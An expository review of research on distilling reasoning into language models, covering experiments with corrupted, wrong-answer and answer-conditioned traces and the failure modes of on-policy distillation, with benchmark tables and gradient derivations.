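A student trained on reasoning traces may learn steps of inference, such as which fact to use and why one line follows from another. Or it may learn working habits that draw out ability it already had, such as checking results, abandoning failed approaches and writing at length. Ren and colleagues' Countdown experiment supports the second explanation, because practice at an arithmetic game improved the student's competition mathematics. A more direct test is to damage one part of the traces and measure how much of the student's gain remains.

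### Imitation in 2023

An influential early study found that students copied a teacher's style more than its ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's responses. Human raters judged the fine-tuned models' responses competitive with ChatGPT's, but on benchmarks, fine-tuning closed little or none of the gap between the open models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily.

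Students now start with much more knowledge than they did then, particularly of mathematics. The style they copy can now also improve their answers, because it can include checking each step, which helps accuracy in a way that a confident tone doesn't. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that words such as "wait" and "maybe" were common in a distilled model's solutions to AIME problems and almost absent from those of a model trained only with RL. These words could reflect useful habits, or they could have no effect on the reasoning.

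### Damaging the traces

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a student model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, which raised its average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 56.7% to 66.3%. They then damaged the traces in many different ways and trained a fresh copy of the student on each version.

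The researchers altered the content of some traces by replacing digits with random ones, removing sentences containing words such as "wait", or using traces that had ended in wrong answers. They altered the structure of others by shuffling steps, deleting them, or replacing them with steps from other traces. A new step began wherever the teacher checked its work or changed direction. The table shows the student's average score by the share of the material they altered.

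| Alteration | 20% or 33% | 50% or 67% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answers | – | – | 63.1 |
| Random digits | 64.5 | 64.2 | 2.7 |
| Keyword sentences removed | 62.3 | 65.9 | 63.0 |
| Steps shuffled | 62.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Steps deleted | 62.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Steps replaced from other traces | 63.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

Differences of 3 or 4 points in this table may be noise. Removing a fifth of the keyword sentences appeared to do more harm than removing all of them, which is hard to explain as a real effect. AIME 2024 counts for a quarter of the average, and three of its 30 problems account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points separating the student trained on wrong answers from the one trained on correct ones.

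The numbers may still have mattered even though the student averaged 62.0% when the researchers randomised 70% of the digits. A random replacement matches the original digit one time in ten, so about 37% of the digits would still be correct, while each of the nine wrong digits would appear only 7% of the time. The correct digit would be the most common by far, so the student could still learn the right arithmetic from the data. With every digit randomised, all ten are equally common and no arithmetic remains to learn, which may explain the sudden fall to 2.7%.

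The structural changes did more damage, except when they affected only a third of the steps. The researchers made these changes only to the exploratory reasoning and left intact the orderly explanation of the solution at the end of each trace. With all the exploratory reasoning deleted, the student averaged 49.5%, below its score before training. It averaged 56.1% with the steps shuffled and 66.3% with them in their original order. The larger tests showed the same pattern, with scores of 79.2%, 81.8% and 89.2% respectively on MATH-500. Shuffled reasoning was better than none, but most of the benefit depended on the order of the steps.

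Students copied the surface features of the damaged traces. After training on shuffled steps, more than 92% of the student's responses opened with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. Students trained on steps from other problems referred to earlier steps that didn't exist. A student that writes longer responses full of such words therefore hasn't necessarily learned to reason.

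Li and colleagues' results suggest that a student can still learn from traces with many false statements if the steps fit together. Their conclusion that structure matters and content doesn't goes too far, because the order in which steps depend on one another is part of an argument's logic.

### Traces that reach the wrong answer

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained more students on traces with wrong answers. They sampled 16 traces from Qwen3-4B for each of 3,000 mathematics problems, which gave 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 incorrect ones. Students from the Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Llama families trained on one set or the other. On mathematics, the incorrect traces produced 94.7% of the improvement from the correct ones. The difference was also small across tests of science, programming and general knowledge, where Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from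 23.7% to 34.7% with correct traces and 34.5% with incorrect ones.

The students hadn't simply memorised the wrong answers. On the training problems, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 13.1% to 34.6% after training on incorrect traces, and to 36.4% after training on correct ones. But a trace of more than a thousand tokens can contain one mistake and many sound steps. The student could have learned valid inferences from those steps, so the result doesn't show that it learned only habits.

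A second experiment is better evidence that students learn habits. Yu and colleagues trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter students only on problems that each student could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. The students improved about as much as those trained on 3,000 random problems. Learning new answers can't explain much of this gain, although a student might still learn a better method for a problem it could already solve.

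The choice of loss function also affected whether students learned the habits found in long traces. Yu and colleagues compared the standard loss, $-\log p$, with an alternative, $-p$, where $p$ is the student's probability for the teacher's token. Their gradients are related by

$$\nabla(-\log p) = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla(-p)$$

A token with a probability of 0.01 therefore has 100 times as much influence under the standard loss as under the alternative. The alternative worked better on short, simple solutions but much worse on traces averaging 9,062 tokens. After training on these long traces with the alternative, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote more than 20,000 tokens per answer on average, compared with about 14,000 and 13,000 under the standard loss. Yu and colleagues suggest that the students had failed to learn improbable but important steps, such as backtracking or stopping at the right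 point.

These findings make it unclear whether filtering out traces with wrong answers is worthwhile. With only 512 correct traces, adding five times as many incorrect ones raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's average score from 20.4% to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew. *Hint Tuning* (2026) also argues for keeping incorrect traces, based on a comparison of training on all 1,000 of its traces with training on only the 421 correct ones. Its filter had mostly removed long attempts at hard problems. But the unfiltered set was larger in both comparisons, so some of the benefit may have come from more data.

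A correct solution can be worse training data than an incorrect one if its form doesn't suit the student. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that model-written traces with wrong answers could produce better students than correct solutions written by people. It attributes this to the model-written text being closer to what the student would write, and paraphrasing the human solutions in a more familiar style improved the results. In Li and colleagues' study, training on short worked solutions lowered the 32-billion-parameter student's average score from 56.7% to 43.8%. The student already wrote longer solutions than these, so the training may have hurt it by shortening them.

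### Irrelevant traces for mazes

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used traces that were unrelated to the problem, whereas wrong traces are at least about the right one. They trained a 380-million-parameter network from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The teacher was A*, a search algorithm, rather than a language model. A* first explores the squares that seem to lie on the shortest route, and each trace listed the squares it considered and their estimated costs.

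The researchers trained one network on paths alone, a second on paths with correct traces, and a third on correct paths with traces of searches through other mazes. They later repeated the comparison by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model, on traces in plain English. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved. The first type of maze is the one used in training, the second has long corridors, and the third has open, cave-like spaces.

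| Model and training data | Training type | Long corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, paths only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| From scratch, correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| From scratch, swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
| Pretrained, paths only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Pretrained, correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Pretrained, swapped traces | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

For the networks trained from scratch, the swapped traces were as useful as the correct ones, so their usefulness didn't depend on teaching a correct search procedure. None of the traces that the third network wrote was a valid search of its maze, yet it solved 83.3% of the mazes. When the researchers trained on a different kind of maze, swapped traces gave better results than correct ones on every test, and did so again when they repeated the training from another random starting point.

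Mixing correct and swapped traces in one dataset lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than meaning. Alternatively, predicting so many traces may have taught an untrained network basic facts about the grid, such as which squares are neighbours.

The results for the pretrained model were different. It could learn the task from paths alone, and adding swapped traces made it slightly worse on two types of maze and much worse on the third. Correct traces raised its score on the long-corridor mazes from 78.2% to 99.3%, and all of its successful solutions there came with valid traces. Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, because the model still scored higher after training on swapped traces than before training. But the comparison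 with paths alone shows that this gain came from the correct paths, not the irrelevant traces. The content of the traces therefore mattered in this second experiment, which is the better guide to reasoning distillation because distillation nearly always starts from a pretrained model.

A pretrained student can also learn to answer correctly despite bad traces. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained small models to answer questions about a passage. Some of the training traces gave the wrong question type and the wrong supporting facts, but the final answers paired with them were always correct. The incorrect traces did not consistently lower accuracy. On one of the datasets, training on answers alone raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 6.35% to 60.33%, so the student could learn much of the task without traces.

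Accuracy can therefore improve while the written reasoning gets worse. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) found this in medical diagnosis, where distillation improved the student's answers but introduced more errors into its reasoning steps, even in responses with correct final answers.

### Traces that justify a known answer

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* that a correct answer doesn't make a trace safe to use. They studied the common practice of showing the teacher the answer to a problem it can't solve, as Magister and colleagues did with PaLM.

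Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write two traces for each of 935 mathematics problems. The prompt for the first contained only the problem, while the prompt for the second also included the answer and a request to reason towards it. All the traces they kept reached the correct answer. They then trained copies of Qwen3-8B on each set of traces, so the model was both teacher and student.

| Test | Answer hidden | Answer shown |
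|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 |

The differences are averages over three training runs, and each run showed a large loss on MATH-500 and AIME. The loss was greatest on harder problems, and there was none on the easiest MATH-500 questions or on two multiple-choice tests. Trace length can't explain the loss, because training on hidden-answer traces shortened to match the others still gave 95.0% on MATH-500.

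Asking the model to justify the answer did more harm than showing it the answer. When Lee and colleagues showed the model the answer but told it to derive the answer first, the student scored 90.7% on MATH-500. With two instructions that were more neutral, the student scored 93.7% and 94.3%.

The main problem seems to be that the model stated the answer early and then argued for it. Students trained on traces that stated the answer in their first fifth scored 64.2%, compared with 86.2% for students trained on the rest. When trained on hidden-answer traces for the same two groups of problems, students scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so the choice of problems didn't cause the gap. Deleting the one line where the answer first appeared, typically 1.4% of the trace, raised the early group's score to 88.8%.

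This fits with the finding that incorrect traces can be useful. A trace that searches for the answer still demonstrates how to search, even if it contains a mistake, whereas one that starts from the answer demonstrates something the student can't do on a new problem, where it doesn't know the answer. The trained model had also become worse at finishing, and gave no usable answer to 7.4% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student. Both findings suggest that students learn a way of working from traces, and Lee and colleagues' experiment shows that they can learn a bad one.

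Kim, Luo and colleagues report a related effect in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* When they gave a teacher rich information about a problem, it expressed less uncertainty, and students trained on its output could get worse at mathematics.

The size of the harm depends on how well the student scored before training. Qwen3-8B started at 95.2%, so it had almost nothing to gain. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student rose from 79.6% to 82.4% with its own answer-justifying traces and to 89.7% with genuine ones. Qwen3-1.7B started at 92.6% and got worse with both sets of traces from Qwen3-8B, falling to 78.9% with the answer-justifying set and 85.7% with the genuine set.

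### When rewriting towards the answer helps

Answer-justifying traces don't always do harm. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several supplied passages, and also tested it on a similar set, 2WikiMultiHopQA, without further training. One method, STaR, keeps the model's correct traces and shows it the answer to the questions it failed. Their own method, ReDiST, has another model edit the student's attempts to fit the evidence, and reveals the answer only when an attempt was wrong.

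| Training data | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.2 | 51.6 |
| Answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 |
| Student's own correct traces | 42.6 | 52.1 |
| STaR | 51.0 | 61.3 |
| ReDiST | 58.4 | 68.6 |

STaR beat the student's unedited traces on both sets, but it also covered questions that the student had failed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of revealing the answer. In a ReDiST test that used the same questions throughout, turning off the editing of failed attempts lowered the score on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 68.6% to 62.6%.

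The type of task may explain the difference from Lee and colleagues' results. These questions come with the facts needed to answer them, and knowing the answer helps the editor find the relevant facts and connect them. In a hard mathematics problem, much of what the student needs to learn is how to search for a method, and a teacher who is given the answer can skip that search. ReDiST also starts from the student's own attempt and checks the edited version against the evidence, which may prevent the worst rationalisations. *TraceForge* (2026) describes a similar difference between tasks in earlier work, where traces reconstructed from known answers sometimes beat the originals but worked less well for programming.

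*Beyond the Answer* also provides evidence that students learn more than the answer from a trace. Training on answers alone raised the student's MuSiQue score by 22 points but lowered its 2WikiMultiHopQA score. When the researchers kept ReDiST's traces in the training examples but trained the student to predict only the answers, it scored 57.3% on MuSiQue and 41.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Most of the transfer to new questions therefore came from learning to write the connecting steps.

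### Students that don't know the subject

Reasoning habits can only draw out knowledge a student already has. Li and colleagues trained eight students on the same 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, and seven improved noticeably. The gains tended to match what each student could already achieve with several attempts per problem. Llama-3.1-8B solved less than 10% of OlympiadBench within eight attempts and improved only slightly after training.

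Corrupted traces do more harm when the student is weak. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) trained OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K's supplied solutions, either unchanged or with realistic errors inserted. Before this training, the model solved 22% of the problems on its first attempt. After training on the unchanged solutions, it solved 43.6% within two attempts. When every training solution contained errors, it solved an average of 13.8% within two attempts, less than it had solved in one attempt before training.

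The student's limited knowledge may not be the only reason for this collapse. Some versions paired correct reasoning with a wrong answer, which trains the student to answer incorrectly. GSM8K solutions are only a few lines long, so one error carried through to the end can spoil most of a solution, whereas a long trace may still contain many good steps. Li and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter student also collapsed when every digit was random, so prior knowledge doesn't protect a student from training data with no correct pattern left in it.

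Training on wrong answers has also done harm outside mathematics. In a reading-comprehension experiment, *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B did significantly worse after training only on traces with incorrect answers than after training only on traces with correct ones. Training on a mixture of the two produced a score in between, which was still better than the original model's. Bhambri and colleagues found no consistent harm on a similar task, but they had kept the final answers correct.

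RL can undo much of the damage from training on corrupt traces. Misra and colleagues followed each round of fine-tuning with RL on the original problems. Every version then solved about 60% within two attempts, however corrupt its fine-tuning data had been. RL without any fine-tuning reached only 35.0%, so fine-tuning helped even when the traces were bad.

That something appears to have been mainly the format. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned the model on eight three-line examples of addition, all with wrong sums, and it reached 69.3% after RL, compared with 60.9% for eight examples with correct sums. Wrong sums have no obvious advantage, so the 8-point difference probably reflects variation between training runs. The examples showed the model how to lay out its reasoning but could not have taught it to solve word problems. RL then provided feedback on whether the reasoning worked.

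## Does training on the student's own attempts work better?

A student trained on fixed traces practises continuing a teacher's reasoning, but on a new problem it has to continue its own, including any mistakes it has already made. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the attempts and the teacher score them. It often works better than training on fixed traces alone, but in 2026 researchers found several conditions in which it fails badly, and that some of the reported gains had simpler causes.

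### How mistakes compound

Suppose a student has a 1% chance at each step of writing something unlike the reasoning in its training data. The chance that it never does this in 300 steps is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. In the other 95% of attempts, it has to continue from unfamiliar text, where its next prediction is more likely to be wrong. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* describes this compounding of errors as the main problem with training on fixed teacher text.

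Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed the problem for imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. They proved that the learner's extra errors can grow with the square of the task's length. To see why, suppose the learner makes a first mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and then gets every remaining step wrong. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of wrong steps is at most

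$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

A learner that makes one mistake per 10,000 steps and never recovers would average 4.5 wrong steps in a 300-step task and 18 in a 600-step task. If it recovered immediately, it would average only 0.03 and 0.06.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed letting the learner act, asking the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and training on those answers. The total number of errors then grows only in proportion to the length of the attempt. The result assumes that the learner can copy the expert well in these new situations, and that the expert could recover from a mistake with a limited number of further errors.

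The quadratic result is a worst case, and language models are usually far from it. A student can word a step differently from its teacher without making a mistake, and it can learn from long traces how to notice an error and go back. DeepSeek's students learned from fixed traces thousands of tokens long and still solved many competition problems, so their unrecoverable errors must have been much rarer than one token in a hundred.

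### Scoring each token

According to Zhang's *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models by training students on text they had generated themselves. *MiniLLM* combined this approach with reverse KL divergence. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* popularised a version that runs on ordinary RL software.

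The student first writes an attempt at a problem. The teacher then reads the attempt and computes the probability it would have given each token after the same preceding text. Each token $y_t$ in the answer to problem $x$ gets the score

$$A_t = \log p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities and $y_{<t}$ is everything the student has written so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −2.3. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is 1.1. Training makes tokens with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable. The student then writes new attempts and the process repeats. The average score over the tokens the student might write is the reverse KL divergence with its sign changed, so raising it brings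 the student closer to the teacher.

RL also uses the student's own attempts, but usually gives each attempt a single score. In Thinking Machines Lab's example, the score shows that the student's answer of "21" is wrong, but not whether the student mixed up the order of operations or made an arithmetic error. On-policy distillation scores every token and doesn't require a known correct answer. *On Policy Distillation* (2026) puts the resulting efficiency gain over RL at 50 to 100 times. Zhang lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose developers have used the method.

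### Accuracy against fixed traces and RL

Developers often train on fixed traces first and then distil on-policy. In *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured what the second stage adds. They fine-tuned three Qwen3 base models on 400,000 examples from OpenThoughts, then continued with on-policy distillation from Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode. The table shows percentages averaged over AMC 2023 and three years of AIME.

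| Student | Accuracy: fixed traces | Accuracy: then on-policy | Best of eight: fixed traces | Best of eight: then on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 20.1 | 20.9 | 38.1 | 35.1 |
| 4 billion | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.5 | 67.2 |
| 8 billion | 52.9 | 58.1 | 72.9 | 75.9 |

The teacher's accuracy was 67.1%. The second stage closed 36% of the remaining gap for the largest student, 19% for the middle one and less than 2% for the smallest. The comparison is biased in favour of on-policy distillation because the students also received more training and a new teacher.

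The two smaller students became more accurate on a typical attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in eight attempts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in a 1.7-billion-parameter student in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*. Distillation clearly helped when they allowed up to 64 attempts per problem, but the advantage shrank as they raised the limit towards 1,024. They conclude that the method helps a student find solutions it could already reach. Tang and Yang (2026) report in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* that Qwen's developers got a different result. On-policy distillation raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts, while RL from the same starting model left it unchanged.

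The method's advantage over RL depends heavily on the teacher. In *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 students on 7,496 mathematics problems. They used Qwen3-8B as the teacher, both before and after training it with RL. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Student | Teacher before RL | Teacher after RL | RL on the student, no teacher |
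|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 19.6 | 27.0 | 26.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 29.2 | 39.0 | 39.5 |
| 4 billion | 36.1 | 52.3 | 51.6 |

The original teacher scored only 38.0%, so the two larger students could overtake it with RL alone. The improved teacher produced much better students, but they were only about as good as those trained with RL and no teacher. Most of these runs used a single random seed, so differences of a point may not mean much. Distillation would be cheaper only for a developer who already has a strong teacher or can use one for several students.

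### When the strongest teacher fails

Wang and colleagues compared four teachers for Qwen3-1.7B-Base: the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, and a version of each with further RL training. The RL-trained 4-billion model was the strongest of the four but by far the worst teacher, and its student stayed near 2% on AIME 2025 throughout training. Students of the two models without further RL training improved quickly but soon levelled off, and the RL-trained 1.7-billion model produced the best final student. Off-policy studies had also found capacity gaps, but rarely such a complete failure to learn.

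To explain it, the researchers measured whether the teacher's scores favoured correct attempts:

$$I = \text{average score per token in correct attempts} - \text{average score per token in wrong attempts}$$

For the strongest teacher, $I$ stayed negative, meaning that the teacher scored the student's wrong attempts higher than the correct ones. For the best teacher, $I$ also started negative but later rose above zero, so $I$ is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one. RL training can't be the whole problem, because Chen and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter student learned well from an even larger RL-trained model.

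Even a useful teacher's scores may be a poor guide to whether an attempt is correct. *DiffGate* (Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B disagreed more with a 1.7-billion-parameter student's wrong attempts than with its right ones. It measured this by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong attempt shows more disagreement than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was 0.50 and 0.49 in mathematics, and 0.60 in programming. Within a wrong attempt, the largest disagreement could fall on an ordinary word rather than the mistake.

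On-policy distillation can still work because it moves the student towards the teacher's habits in general. The ordinary Qwen3 teachers in Wang and colleagues' study had an $I$ near zero, yet their students improved quickly at first. But this training also treats a correct solution in an unfamiliar style like a mistake. A stronger model also isn't better at every step. In *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation*, Saadi and Wang (2026) had a judge model rate the next steps proposed by a student and its larger teacher. It rated the student's step at least as good at 28.8% of the points compared, though the judge had only 1.5 billion parameters and could have misjudged many of them.

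Tiwari and colleagues responded by combining RL with teacher scores. They applied the scores only to failed attempts, and most strongly on problems the student rarely solved. Compared with RL alone, this raised programming accuracy by 1.7 and 1.8 points for two students. Mathematics accuracy changed by no more than half a point, but the chance of solving a problem within eight attempts rose by 1.1 and 3.9 points.

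### Unreliable feedback late in an attempt

The student's text can also drift away from what the teacher would write, and the further it drifts, the less useful the teacher's probabilities may be as a guide to continuing well. In *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) found that the divergence between teacher and student grew with position in the attempt. When they trained students on one tenth of each attempt at a time, the early and middle parts helped most, and training on late parts could leave the student worse than before.

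They therefore tried stopping every training attempt early, at a fixed fraction of the usual 15,360-token limit. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics competitions and training time on eight GPUs for two student-teacher pairs of 1.5-billion-parameter models. Student A was DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, and its teacher was the same model after further RL training.

| Part of the length limit used | Student A | Hours | Student B | Hours |
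|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54.8 | 29.7 | 73.0 | 39.6 |
| First 50% | 55.1 | 18.1 | 73.7 | 20.0 |
| First 25% | 55.0 | 10.2 | 73.9 | 10.4 |
| First 10% | 53.3 | 5.3 | 74.1 | 5.2 |

Training on only the first tenth of each attempt took less than a fifth of the time. It lowered Student A's score by 1.5 points and didn't lower Student B's. RL can't use this shortcut so easily, because it normally needs a final answer to check. The shortcut depends on the teacher's useful habits appearing early. In a simulated navigation task where the agent had to get around an obstacle later on, training on the first fifth of each attempt gave a success rate of zero, compared with 100% for whole attempts.

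Zhang, Chai and colleagues also swapped the roles of Student A and its teacher. The stronger model's performance then fell towards that of the weaker model teaching it. On-policy distillation trains a student to match its teacher, whether or not that improves the student.

### Agreement on nonsense

When a student starts repeating itself, the teacher may predict the repetition too. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed a fixed set of mathematics problems through training and found that the share of attempts containing loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%. One attempt contained the sentence "I hope it is correct" 149 times. After sixteen repetitions of a phrase, the divergence between teacher and student was 63 times smaller than before, and the teacher continued the loop in 93% of cases. The teacher's scores were therefore close to zero in these loops, where the student most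 needed correction.

Averaging scores over an attempt creates another problem. Wang and colleagues found that it can reward the student for adding filler or for stopping early. Suppose a wrong attempt has 200 tokens with a total score of −100, an average of −0.5. Adding 800 filler tokens that score zero raises the average to −0.1, even though the reasoning is no better. In other runs, the student wrote a familiar opening sentence and stopped, which earned a good average because it avoided all the difficult steps. In both cases, the average score rose while accuracy fell. Limiting the size of each token's score prevented both failures.

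### Tokens the student almost never writes

A student that writes its own training text can learn only from tokens it is willing to write. The loss makes this worse. Before a model computes probabilities, it computes a raw number $z$, called a logit, for each token. With $p$ as the teacher's probability for a token and $q$ as the student's, Chen and colleagues give the derivatives as

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{reverse KL}}{\partial z} = q\left(\log\frac{q}{p} - \text{reverse KL}\right) \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{forward KL}}{\partial z} = q - p$$

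Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the teacher gives the first a probability of 0.9 while the student gives it 0.0001. Forward KL pushes that token's logit up with a gradient of about 0.9. Reverse KL's gradient is about 0.0011, roughly 800 times smaller, because it is multiplied by the student's probability for the token. If training scores only the token the student samples, the first token will come up about once in 10,000 tries.

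Training on the student's own attempts can fail when the student and teacher use different special tokens to end a response, as Qwen3-1.7B-Base and its Qwen3-8B teacher did in an experiment by Zhang, Liao and colleagues. Training suppressed the student's ending token because the teacher gave it almost no probability, and couldn't reinforce the teacher's token because the student almost never wrote it. The student stopped finishing its answers, which grew longer and more repetitive. Giving both models the same ending token, or leaving those tokens out of the update, prevented this. Wang and colleagues used the same student, so a similar mismatch may have affected some of their runs.

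One bad token can also disrupt learning on other tokens, because all their probabilities depend on the same weights. In a batch that Zhang, Liao and colleagues examined, one ending token scored −22.5, meaning that the teacher gave it a probability about six billion times lower than the student did. That token accounted for 32% of the influence that 200 tokens had on one another's updates. When the researchers updated the student on a single token, that token's probability nearly always moved in the direction of its score, compared with only about half the time in ordinary training.

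One remedy is to fine-tune the student on teacher traces first, which makes the teacher's tokens likely enough to appear in the student's own attempts. The other is to use forward KL where the student gives too little probability to the teacher's likely tokens. Zhang, Liao and colleagues found that this raised average mathematics accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points over ordinary on-policy distillation and lengthened each training step by less than 7%. Yu and colleagues reported a larger gain from a related method that also limits extreme penalties. It raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base from 6.9% to about 20% and cut its average answer from 22,395 tokens to 7,294. Most of that gain probably came from preventing a collapse, since the ordinary version was failing so badly.

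### Skills without facts

Stating a new fact often takes a token the student would never have written, so reverse KL should transfer facts poorly. Tang and Yang tested this with invented facts that no model could have seen. Each fact was a table assigning a random digit to every pair of digits, so a student could learn the entries only by memorising them. Each problem combined seven lookups, either in a chain, where each result feeds into the next step, or in a tree, where the model works out separate branches and then joins them.

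They trained four small models on 20 tables and on chains. From each model they made two teachers, one that had also learned five more tables and one that had also learned to solve trees. They then distilled each teacher on-policy, with reverse KL, into a copy of the original model. The tree teacher's students solved 79.1% of problems with unseen tree shapes, compared with 0.7% for students whose teacher had learned nothing new. The table teacher's students correctly answered only 13.1% of single lookups in the new tables and 0.5% of chains that used them. Their working kept the right format but contained the wrong digits.

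The researchers also varied whether the student or the teacher generated the training text, and which divergence they used. With forward KL, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the new facts rose from 11.0% to 54.1%, and Gemma-2-2B's from 33.0% to 94.1%. Factual recall was almost the same whichever one generated the text.

For trees, however, training on the student's own text did help. This is the most direct evidence for on-policy training because everything else stayed the same. Accuracy rose in three of four comparisons, and correct solutions became more likely in all four. With forward KL, for example, the average surprisal of a correct solution under Qwen3-4B fell from 2.13 to 1.15 bits, equivalent to raising its typical probability from 23% to 45%. ToDi, a method that mixes both divergences token by token, did best on both tasks, with 64.3% on facts and 86.4% on unseen trees.

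Tang and Yang then repeated the comparison with real material. One teacher had learned the answers to 809 questions about events in 2026 and scored 84.6% on them. Its student trained on the same questions but scored 9.6%, slightly below the 11.3% it scored before training. Another teacher scored 43.8% on recent competition mathematics, and its student improved from 17.4% to 23.9%. That closed a quarter of the gap between student and teacher, but it was only 13 more correct answers on 201 test problems. The evidence that facts don't transfer is therefore stronger than the evidence that mathematical skill does.

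In He and colleagues' mid-training experiment, forward KL didn't improve factual recall, probably because the teacher's predictions were uncertain for most of the missing facts. Tang and Yang's fact teacher had learned the new tables well. To learn a fact, a student seems to need both a teacher that has learned it and a loss that raises the probability of tokens the student would not have written.

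The reasoning gains may not always require a teacher. Tang and Yang cite an experiment by Ding and Zhang (2026) in which suppressing the student's own low-probability tokens was enough to match the gains from on-policy distillation. This can't explain the tree results, where the student had almost no successful attempts to learn from, but it may explain some improvements on ordinary mathematics.

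### Problems the student never solves

The same distinction applies to whole problems. Chen and colleagues sampled eight attempts at each training problem from both the student and the RL-trained teacher. They called a problem a knowledge gap if the teacher solved it at least once and the student never did, and a precision gap if the student solved it sometimes but less often than the teacher. On the remaining problems, the teacher did no better than the student.

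For the 0.6-billion-parameter student, 23% of problems were knowledge gaps and 54% were precision gaps. For the 1.7-billion-parameter student, the shares were 7% and 36%. These labels are rough. A student that solves a problem one time in ten has a 43% chance of failing all eight attempts, so some "knowledge gaps" must be problems the student could already solve occasionally.

A student with a precision gap already produces some correct solutions and mostly needs to drop bad choices. If it has a knowledge gap instead, it needs steps it hasn't written, and its own attempts may never reach a point where the teacher can demonstrate them. When researchers trained students on the same problems with forward and reverse KL divergence, the results fit this distinction. Across three student sizes, students trained with forward KL solved 46%, 55% and 62% of the test problems they had never solved before,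 compared with 40%, 50% and 59% for reverse KL. On problems that students already solved sometimes, reverse KL reduced performance in fewer cases.

Chen and colleagues then used forward KL for knowledge gaps and reverse KL for precision gaps, updated only selected tokens, and skipped the other problems. The students averaged 28.9%, 40.5% and 54.3%, which was 1.5 to 2 points better than ordinary on-policy distillation and 1 to 3 points better than RL alone. Skipping problems with an ordinary loss lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 5.6 points, partly because the students received fewer updates, so skipping didn't produce the gain.

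### When the student is its own teacher

In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that sees extra information, such as a correct solution or an error message. The student writes an attempt without this information, and the teacher scores each token. If self-distillation worked well, a developer could get detailed feedback without a stronger model. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) re-examined two methods that had been reported to produce better results than RL.

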